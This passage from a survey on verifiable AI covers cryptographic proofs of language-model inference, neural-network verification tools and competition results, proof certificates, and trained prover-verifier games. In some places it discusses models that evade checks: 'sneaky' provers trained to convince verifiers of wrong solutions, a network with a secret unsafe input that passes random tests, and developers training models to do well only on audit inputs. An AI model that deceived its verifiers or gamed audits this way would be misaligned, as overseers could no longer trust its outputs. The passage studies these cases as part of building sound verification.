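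Newer systems prove that a language model computed its output correctly. Most of this computation is matrix multiplication, which suits the sum-check protocol because each entry of the product is a sum. A sum of 4,096 products takes 12 rounds, and the prover can easily add up all the terms. Functions such as softmax, which turns scores into positive weights that add up to 1, are not polynomials, so the prover instead shows that every input-output pair it used appears in a fixed table of correct pairs.

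These newer systems are arguments. The prover commits to the model's weights, and a cheater who could break the commitment could switch to other weights unnoticed. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, collected the costs that the developers report:

| System | Model | Prover's time | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion parameters | 803 s for 2,048 tokens | one A100 graphics processor |
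| zkGPT | GPT-2 | 21.8 s per inference | CPU server |
| DeepProve | GPT-2, 124 million parameters | 0.34 s per token at best | CPU server |
| DeepProve | Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 0.7 s per token at best | CPU server |
| zkAgent | GPT-2 | 0.30 s per token | CPU server |
| Attestable | Gemma 4, 31 billion parameters | 0.019 s per token | one H100 graphics processor |

Tokens are the word pieces that a language model reads and writes. The rows are not directly comparable because they differ in hardware, security level and input length. Attestable's figure comes from a company blog post without peer review. If correct, it would make that system about 16 times as fast per token as zkAgent, on a far larger model.

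In their own tests, Xia and colleagues found that zkLLM took 47.8 seconds to prove one layer of a seven-billion-parameter model on 2,048 tokens, 249 times as long as running the layer. At that rate, all 32 layers would take about 25 minutes. In another test, in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), zkLLM took 388 seconds for a whole model of this size, so hardware, settings and code version can change the result by a factor of four. The proof was 183 kilobytes, and the verifier checked it in 2.4 seconds.

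Memory is also a limit. DeepProve used 260 gigabytes of main memory to prove a run of the small Gemma model on 1,024 tokens. *NanoZK* (2026) shortens the wait by proving each layer separately and using hashes to link each layer's output to the next layer's input. With enough machines, the user waits only for the ordinary run and the slowest layer's proof, but the total work does not shrink.

Checking only part of the run takes much less computation. In the protocol of *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, the prover commits to all of the network's intermediate values in 5.8 milliseconds and then reveals those on a path through the network. The verifier checks them in about 12 milliseconds but cannot detect errors outside that path.

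Even a full inference proof does not show that the output is correct or safe, or that the provider used a capable model. A provider can choose weights that make a nominally large model compute no more than a small one would. The proof also covers a version of the model in which the weights and intermediate values are rounded to integers. The code can also omit necessary checks. Xia and colleagues tested a reworked version of zkLLM and found that the verifier still accepted after they changed the weights, because the code did not tie the weights to the claim.

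### Lists of inputs and random samples

A claim about a list of inputs is a universal claim over a small set, like the claim about the contract with 1,000 passages. The prover can prove each output separately, but it needs to commit to the weights only once. Some of the remaining work depends little on the length of the input. Xia and colleagues measured this with VeriLoRA, a system that proves steps of fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. For a model with seven billion parameters, opening the commitment to the weights took about 11.5 seconds whether the input had 64 tokens or 2,048. Opening the commitments to intermediate values took 6.2 seconds for the shorter input and 54.6 seconds for the longer one.

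*zkLLMPoT* (2026) uses such a list to audit a trained model. The developer commits to the weights, an auditor picks the inputs, and the prover shows how well the model scores on them. The auditor should pick the inputs after the developer commits, since otherwise the developer could train the model to behave well on those inputs only. For 512 tokens, proving the operations that the system covers took 15.7 seconds with 125 million parameters and 130.6 seconds with 13 billion, so a model 104 times as large took 8.3 times as long. For the larger model, 1,000 such inputs would take about 36 hours on one graphics processor.

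Testing a network on random inputs can bound its failure rate. If the network fails on a share p of all inputs, the probability of seeing no failures in N independent random inputs is (1 − p)ᴺ. For p = 1 in a million, this probability falls to 5% at N = 2,995,731. A verifier that sees no failures in that many samples can therefore rule out a failure rate of one in a million or more at 95% confidence.

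A verifier with access to the network can run these samples without a prover. If the weights are secret, the prover has to prove every run. At 131 seconds each, three million proofs would take more than 12 years on one graphics processor, or four and a half days on 1,000 of them. Spot checks would not be enough, because a dishonest prover would need to falsify only the few runs that failed. Someone or something also has to judge whether each of the three million outputs is safe.

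A low failure rate can still leave many failures. If the valve with 100 switches fails on one in a million settings, it fails on about 10²⁴ settings. Attackers search for the inputs that fail, so the failure rate on random inputs is a poor guide to their chances of success. The network with a secret unsafe input, from the section on oversight, would pass any realistic number of random tests. The result also holds only for the distribution the verifier sampled, and users may send different inputs.

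### Bounds that hold for every input

Interval propagation is a fast way to prove a universal claim about a network. Working layer by layer from the input, it computes a range for each node that is guaranteed to contain the node's value for every allowed input. The upper bound on a weighted sum uses the upper end of each incoming range where the weight is positive and the lower end where it is negative. The lower bound uses the opposite ends. Each weight is multiplied twice, so the method takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

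The ranges are always correct but can be too wide. Take the network

y = ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a)

with a and b between 0 and 1. Both differences lie between −1 and 1, so each ReLU node gives at most 1, and the method concludes that y is at most 2. But y is the distance between a and b, which never exceeds 1. The method ignores that both nodes depend on the same inputs, so it allows a − b and b − a to be 1 at the same time.

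Splitting the inputs into two cases gives the true bound. If a is at least b, then a − b lies between 0 and 1 and b − a is at most 0. The first node outputs at most 1 and the second outputs 0, so y is at most 1. The case where b is larger works the same way.

For this network, a better method finds the true bound without a split. Linear bound propagation describes the limits of each node as linear functions of the inputs instead of fixed numbers. For t between −1 and 1, ReLU(t) is at most (t + 1)/2, so

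y ≤ (a − b + 1)/2 + (b − a + 1)/2 = 1

The terms with a and b cancel, which could not happen with fixed ranges. The safety certificate for the small formula's network in the first section is also a linear bound, because it replaces each ReLU(t) with its lower bound t. Interval propagation would fail on that network because it would allow all four clause values to be 1 at once.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports how 13 tools performed on larger networks, using hardware of equal cost. SuperSimple, a baseline tool, searches briefly for a counterexample, then tries linear bounds, and stops if they are too loose. It proved 544 claims, while the winner, α,β-CROWN, which also splits cases, proved 1,982. The gap is partly because SuperSimple took part in 17 benchmarks and the winner in 24, and because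 some benchmarks leave out claims that simple linear bounds can prove. On networks that detect malware, with up to 1.5 million parameters, SuperSimple proved 120 claims and the winner 121.

Bound propagation is a polynomial-time computation, so a prover can use GKR or an argument system to prove that it ran the propagation correctly. Interval propagation needs twice as many multiplications as a run of the network, so proving it should take roughly twice as much computation as proving one output. The prover must round upper bounds up and lower bounds down, or they may not hold. The proof is useful when the weights are secret, because a verifier that has the weights can compute the bounds itself.

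Unless P equals NP, every polynomial-time method fails to prove some true claims. Which ones it fails to prove depends on the method and the network, and developers can train networks to be easier to verify. Ladner and colleagues report that one image classifier trained this way labels 83.5% of its test images correctly, and that a tool proved for 66.0% of the images that the label stays correct when every colour value changes by up to 2/255 of its range. For changes of up to 8/255, the figures for a network of the same design trained for that range are 57.2% and 35.5%.

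### Branch and bound

When linear bounds are too loose, a tool can use branch and bound. It picks an undecided ReLU node, treats active and inactive as separate cases, and computes new bounds for each. It then splits every case that remains open. This always settles a claim about a ReLU network eventually, because the network is linear once the state of every node is fixed. With k undecided nodes, there are up to 2ᵏ cases.

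The example needs more splits if the network computes

y = ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a) + ReLU(a + b − 1) + ReLU(1 − a − b)

This y also never exceeds 1, but linear bounds only show that it is at most 2, since they allow each pair of nodes to add up to 1. Splitting on the sign of a − b alone still gives 2, so a tool also has to split on the sign of a + b − 1, which makes four cases. If a ≥ b and a + b ≥ 1, for example, y equals (a − b) + (a + b − 1) = 2a − 1, which is at most 1. Thirty independent splits would make about a billion cases, which would take 12 days to check at a thousand per second.

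In practice, one bound often settles many cases at once. In the competition's main track, α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of 3,373 claims, 1,182 of them by finding counterexamples. The time limit averaged about 140 seconds per claim. The table shows its results on some of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Claims | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of a drone controller | 275 | 80 | 68 | 12 | 0 |
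| Random Boolean formulas | 100 to 35,000 | 100 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs, with binary weights | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

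The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a claim is to prove. VGG-16 is by far the largest network in the table, but some of the claims about it allow changes to only a single pixel, which probably leaves few nodes undecided. PyRAT, which came third overall, proved 15 of the 18 true claims about VGG-16 but none of the 68 about the drone controller, which has only 275 parameters.

The way a network is written can also affect whether an efficient prover can establish a claim about it. One benchmark contains networks rewritten to compute the same function with more undecided nodes, along with some of the original networks. SuperSimple proved only 28 of the benchmark's 96 true claims.

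The benchmark turns Boolean formulas with up to 100 variables and up to five clauses per variable into networks, much as Katz and colleagues did. Four tools decided all 100 instances within the time limit. But the formulas are small and random, and larger or more carefully chosen ones would be harder.

The ACAS Xu results show that verification tools can improve a lot while the worst case stays the same. When researchers first verified these 300-node networks, checking a claim took anywhere from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2026 three tools settled all 186 claims, with a limit of 116 seconds per claim.

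Hard claims are still common. The six image classifiers trained for verification have 60,000 claims to check, one per network for each of 10,000 test images. With 1,000 seconds per claim, α,β-CROWN left 2,994 of them undecided, or about 5%. For one network, the share was 14%.

### Certificates from verification tools

A tool can show a counterexample to prove a claim false, but when it reports that a claim holds, users have to trust thousands of lines of optimized code. Eight of the 13 tools in the competition, including α,β-CROWN, gave at least one answer that the organizers counted as incorrect or that lacked a valid counterexample. SobolBox's developer acknowledges that the tool sometimes reports that a claim holds only because sampling and optimization found no violation. On a benchmark with 21 claims about image generators, the organizers penalized two of SobolBox's answers.

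Other errors may go unnoticed, because the competition accepts the answer that a claim holds unless another tool finds a valid counterexample. For the small vision transformers, the tool ACT reported that all 200 claims hold and received full points, while the winner proved 123. The results do not show whether ACT's other answers are right. Vibecheck, which its developers wrote in two months, mostly with the AI model Claude Opus 4.8, came second overall. It gave no incorrect answers, but few users would want to rely on that record alone.

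Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, therefore extended the verification tool Marabou to write a certificate when a claim holds. The certificate is a tree that repeats the tool's case splits. At the end of each branch, the network must satisfy linear equations and inequalities that rule out a counterexample. The certificate lists multipliers for combining these constraints into a contradiction. In the case where a ≥ b and a + b ≥ 1, a counterexample would need 2a − 1 > 1. Multiplying the input limit a ≤ 1 by 2 and subtracting 1 gives 2a − 1 ≤ 1, so there is none. Farkas's lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever linear constraints contradict each other.

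The checker goes through the tree, confirms that the splits cover all cases, and does the arithmetic at the end of each branch. It also checks the tool's lemmas, which are tighter limits derived for individual nodes. For example, if the input to a ReLU node is never positive, its output is 0. If rounding errors led the tool to a wrong conclusion, the check fails at that branch and the checker warns the user. Another solver can then work on that branch, and its proof can replace the faulty part.

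The size of a certificate depends heavily on the number of splits, which can be exponential in the number of nodes. Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025), in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, note that storing a whole proof can take a lot of memory even for small networks. As a rough estimate, if a certificate for an ACAS Xu network stores one multiplier for each of the 300 ReLU nodes and five outputs, each branch takes about 2.4 kilobytes, and checking it takes about 13,000 multiplications, one per weight. A tree with a million branches would take 2.4 gigabytes, and a computer that does a billion multiplications per second would check it in about 13 seconds. Lemmas would increase both the size and the checking time. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) studies how to make such certificates smaller.

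Users still have to trust the checker, but it is much simpler than the tool. Marabou's first checker was a C++ program that used floating-point numbers, so rounding errors could affect it too. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, 2024) presents a rewrite in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover, and formally proves the mathematics behind the checker, including Farkas's lemma. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) recommends this approach because verifying a whole verification tool is usually infeasible. According to *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025), newer tools that give only probabilistic guarantees do not have certificates yet, and their checkers would need formalized probability theory.

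As with a SAT solver's refutation, a prover can commit to a long certificate with a hash tree and prove that the checker would accept it. The prover can keep the weights secret by using an argument that hides them.

As with UNSAT, no kind of certificate is short for every true claim unless NP equals coNP. But the size of a certificate for a particular network also depends on Marabou's method, which builds a tree of case splits and uses linear reasoning at the end of each branch. Another kind of certificate could be much shorter for the same claim, just as Extended Frege can give a short refutation where resolution cannot. The competition's organizers list mandatory certificates as a longer-term goal.

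### Arbitrary universal claims

If no tool can settle a claim, the prover can use the sum-check protocol or GKR, but this takes exponential computation. Complexity theory suggests that any future tool will also need exponential computation for some networks. It does not explain why today's tools leave 77 claims about small vision transformers open, or show whether a similar claim about a particular language model has a short proof.

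Inference proofs already cover models with 13 billion parameters, and perhaps 31 billion, while the largest network in the competition has 138 million. Claims about language models are also hard to state, because verification tools need precise sets of inputs and unsafe outputs, and nobody knows how to describe "harmful advice" with a list of linear inequalities.

One benchmark in the competition approaches this problem with a small classifier that decides, for example, whether a user is asking if they are talking to a machine. A language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers. The benchmark's designers then alter a sentence in ways that preserve its meaning, by changing letters, words or the whole phrasing, and draw the smallest box that contains all the resulting points. Each claim is that the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in one such box. Ladner and colleagues report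 that α,β-CROWN proved 418 of 1,080 such claims and refuted the other 662. The point used to refute a claim may not correspond to any actual sentence, and a proof does not cover paraphrases whose points lie outside the box.

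## Experiments with models trained to act as provers

People wrote the provers in the earlier sections by hand, as solvers, circuit evaluators or verification tools. Since 2021 researchers have also trained neural networks to act as provers. None of the main experiments involves UNSAT or counting, and in most of them the honest prover needs to do only a little computation.

### Verifiers that learn along with the prover

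In *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained two networks together. The verifier earns a reward for answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and the prover earns one whenever the verifier answers yes. In one task, each 10-by-10-pixel image contains a single red or blue plus sign. The verifier has to identify its colour but can look at only part of the image. The prover learned to send the coordinates of the plus, and the verifier learned to look there. If the plus had the wrong colour, the prover sent the coordinates of the most convincing patch it could find, and the verifier rejected it.

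To test soundness, Anil and colleagues froze the verifier and trained the prover further against it. Precision, the share of yes answers that are right, stayed at 1.0. It was 0.99 when they optimized the messages directly instead of using the prover. A verifier trained with an always helpful prover had a precision of 0 on both tests.

*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) uses a similar game to make solutions to grade-school maths problems easier for people to check. A model from the GPT-4 family plays two roles. In the "helpful" role, it is rewarded for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in the "sneaky" role, for wrong solutions that convince the verifier. The verifier is a much smaller model, and in some runs it had a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute.

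When the prover was trained for correctness alone, contractors with 45 seconds per solution found its work increasingly hard to judge. Training it with a prover-verifier game kept its solutions readable but made them less accurate. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports 60% accuracy with the game and 80% with training for correctness alone.

Kim and Lee avoid this loss by dividing the work between two models. A solver first learns to get answers right, and a second model then learns to rewrite its solutions for the verifier. With small, older models, the solver answered 57.0% of test problems correctly, and 56.9% of the rewritten solutions were correct. A prover trained in the ordinary game answered 22.3% correctly. Kim and Lee suspect that this prover did badly partly because it could not reason before writing its proof. They did not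 test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check.

Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, let the prover and verifier exchange several messages. In their first task, the verifier must decide whether two graphs of about ten nodes are relabelled copies of each other. It can pick a node in one graph and ask the prover for the matching node in the other. Verifiers learned the task almost perfectly, while a single message from the prover did not improve their performance.

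Hammond and Adam-Day's second task was to decide whether a Python program meets its written specification. GPT-4o was the prover and GPT-4o-mini the verifier, and the faulty programs typically differed from correct ones by only seven characters. The best protocols raised accuracy by about 11% over a verifier trained alone. Some of this gain may be due to the training method, because that verifier became much more accurate when they mixed true labels into its training data.

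In all these experiments the verifier is itself a trained network, so the only evidence of its soundness comes from the attacks that researchers have tried. Kirchner and colleagues trained new sneaky provers against frozen verifiers. These provers could still fool verifiers a thousandth of their size until the fourth round of training. After the first round, they failed to fool verifiers ten times larger within 8,000 training steps, but a longer or different attack might succeed.

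Two other papers do not train the prover. *Verify to Amplify* (2026) trains a verifier to check a fixed model's reasoning, and *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) studies a person who may make mistakes when checking a fixed model's answers.

### A fixed verifier

In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (2024), Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues train only the prover. Their verifier is an ordinary algorithm that has been proved sound, and they use the term "self-proving" for a model that learns to convince it.

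In one experiment, a small transformer with 6.3 million parameters finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers up to 10,000 and gives two more numbers as proof. For 21 and 15, the answer is 3 and the proof is −2 and 3, because −2 · 21 + 3 · 15 = 3. The verifier checks this equation and confirms that 3 divides both 21 and 15. Any common divisor of 21 and 15 also divides the left side of the equation, so it must divide 3. This proves a universal claim, that every common divisor of the two numbers is at most 3.

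| Training | Correct answers | Answers with an accepted proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | – |
| Answers and proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Answers and proofs, then rewards from the verifier | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Answers, proofs and intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

The second model got almost every answer right but could prove fewer than two thirds of them. The model in the third row earned a reward whenever the verifier accepted, and this stage of training took four million iterations. The model that was also trained on intermediate steps of Euclid's algorithm needed only 100,000. Amit and colleagues note that developers now use a version of the reward method, called reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, to train full-scale language models.

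### Completeness on most inputs

Completeness requires a prover to succeed on every true claim. A trained network cannot be expected to do that, so Amit and colleagues measure its average success. A model's verifiability is the probability that the verifier accepts its answer and proof on an input drawn at random from a fixed distribution. Soundness is still a property of the verifier and holds for every input and every prover. If the verifier accepts a wrong answer with probability at most s, a model with verifiability β answers correctly with probability at least β − s. In the divisor experiment s is 0, so the verifier never accepts a wrong answer, though the best model failed to give an acceptable proof 4% of the time.

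The theorems on weak provers concern all unsatisfiable formulas. If a model can prove most formulas from some distribution, running the prover and the verifier on one machine decides most of those formulas, but this does not give an algorithm for UNSAT. For example, suppose that 96% of the formulas in a collection contain both the clause x and the clause (not x), and the rest are very hard. A prover that only looks for such a pair has a verifiability of 96% on this collection, even if NP is not contained in BPP and no polynomial-size prover can handle every formula.

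So a high score may come mainly from easy inputs, and it is weak evidence of how the model would do on inputs from another source. On some distributions, however, average success would be as remarkable as success on every input. Richard Lipton showed in 1991 that an algorithm for the permanent that is right on nearly all matrices modulo a large prime can be turned into one that is right on all of them. To find the permanent of a matrix A, the new algorithm picks a random matrix R and uses the original one to compute the permanents of A + R, A + 2R and so on. Each of these matrices is random on its own, so the original algorithm is probably right about all of them. Their permanents lie on a low-degree polynomial whose value at 0 is the permanent of A. A self-proving model for random matrices would therefore give a fast algorithm for a #P-complete problem.

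### The honest prover's task in these experiments

| Experiment | Claim | Honest prover's task |
|---|---|---|
| Anil and colleagues | the plus in this image has a certain colour | search 64 positions |
| Kirchner and colleagues; Kim and Lee | this solution to a school problem is correct | a few steps of arithmetic |
| Hammond and Adam-Day, graphs | these two graphs are copies of each other | match about ten nodes |
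| Hammond and Adam-Day, programs | this program meets its specification | understand a short program |
| Amit and colleagues | this is the greatest common divisor | fewer than 20 divisions |

Besides the common divisors, only the programs involve a universal claim, because a correct program must give the right output on every input. But Hammond and Adam-Day treated human-written solutions as correct, and counted an altered program as faulty if it failed any of a finite list of tests. The experiment therefore measures how well a verifier can tell the two kinds of program apart, which does not require a proof about all inputs.

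Anil and colleagues compare their single-message game to NP, and Kirchner and colleagues do the same for theirs. Hammond and Adam-Day's many-round protocol can in theory cover all of PSPACE if the prover has unlimited computing power, but their networks are small and do a fixed amount of computation per message.

Training a sum-check prover for UNSAT would be difficult even for small formulas. Amit and colleagues trained on about a million examples, which they could produce with Euclid's algorithm. If an honest sum-check prover takes one second on a formula with 30 variables, a million example conversations take 12 days on one machine. With 40 variables, they would take about 32 years.

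Training with rewards from the verifier does not require such examples, but it only helps if the verifier sometimes accepts. An untrained model would have to guess several exact numbers modulo a large prime, so it would almost never earn a reward. Even a model that gets each message right with probability 99% would complete a conversation of 100 rounds without an error only 37% of the time.

Amit and colleagues also suggest generating examples by choosing the proof first and building the problem from it. For instance, a trainer can choose the prime factors of p − 1, multiply them, add 1 and keep the result if it is prime. This gives a prime p together with the factors of p − 1, which are hard to find from p alone. Similarly, a trainer could choose a short refutation and hide its clauses in a large formula. This would supply refutations but not sum-check messages, which also depend on all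 the other clauses. The model still has to find the hidden proof for a new problem, and Amit and colleagues warn that it may instead learn to recognize how the trainer built the examples.

### Language models on unsatisfiable formulas

Several studies have tested whether language models can decide satisfiability, which is less than a prover has to do. In *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs*, Zhang, Chen and Chen (2026) tested 12 models, including GPT-5, on more than 2,700 formulas with three literals per clause. They call the models' abilities "very limited", particularly above 25 variables. Accuracy fell sharply as the number of variables grew. GPT-5 did well on small formulas but also declined.

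Many models tended to call every formula satisfiable, which gives a high score if most test formulas are satisfiable. Zhang and colleagues therefore built pairs of almost identical formulas, one satisfiable and one not, and counted a pair as correct only if the model got both right. Under this rule, a model that always answers "satisfiable" scores zero even though it is right on half of the formulas.

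By contrast, GPT-5, o1 and DeepSeek's reasoning model scored very high on pairs of formulas with more than 50 variables when each clause had two literals. A simple polynomial-time algorithm can decide formulas of this kind. So the number of variables is a poor measure of difficulty for these models, as it is for solvers.

Zhang and colleagues also asked the models how often they had branched and backtracked. On random formulas with 75 variables, a conventional solver branches most at about 4.3 clauses per variable, where satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas are about equally common. The models' reported numbers had no such peak, so they probably do not come from a real search.

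Two other studies found the same bias towards "satisfiable", and a third found the same decline with size:

- In *The Tell-Tale Trace* (2026), Llama3-70B was right about 52.6% of satisfiable formulas and 15.9% of unsatisfiable ones at what the paper calls frontier levels of difficulty. It wrongly called 80% of the unsatisfiable ones satisfiable.
- *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (2026) gives an error rate of 88.3% for Llama-3.3-70B on unsatisfiable formulas.
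- *Natural Language Satisfiability* (2025) tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 on problems in ordinary sentences, and their accuracy also fell as the number of variables grew.

Even a correct "unsatisfiable" counts in these scores without a refutation, which a prover would have to supply.

When a model can call a solver, its task is to state the problem correctly, and the solver does the search. *SAT-RL* (2026) trains language models to translate logic problems written in ordinary language into programs, which then run in a separate environment. Some of the problems involve counting. One has the solutions (2, 7), (5, 5), (8, 3) and (11, 1), so the correct answer is 4. If such a system acts as a prover, the solver accounts for most of its running time, and the verifier has to check both the translation and the solver's result.

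There seem to be no published measurements of how well unaided models count satisfying assignments as formulas grow. Counting them is closer to the sum-check prover's task than answering a yes-or-no question.

### What these results say about larger models

A formula with 25 variables has about 34 million assignments, which an ordinary program can try in well under a second. A language model that fails on such a formula may have lost track of a long calculation or never attempted one, but the exponential growth in the number of assignments is not the cause. Larger models and longer reasoning could therefore do much better without contradicting complexity theory. GPT-5 is more than a year old, and newer models may already handle formulas with more than 25 variables.

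Success at a larger size would not refute the theorems either, since they set no limit for any particular number of variables. To learn how a model's computation grows with formula size, researchers would have to measure it, including reasoning tokens and calls to other programs, on increasingly large formulas from a fixed source. Computation that grows slowly over the tested range could still grow steeply beyond it.

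The experiments with trained provers show that networks can learn to produce proofs when honest proofs take little computation, and that a fixed, sound verifier protects the user when the prover fails. But they leave a similar gap, because an experiment on common divisors cannot show whether a larger model would find refutations that today's solvers miss. Testing this would require unsatisfiable formulas on which those solvers fail, and a checker that accepts only complete refutations.
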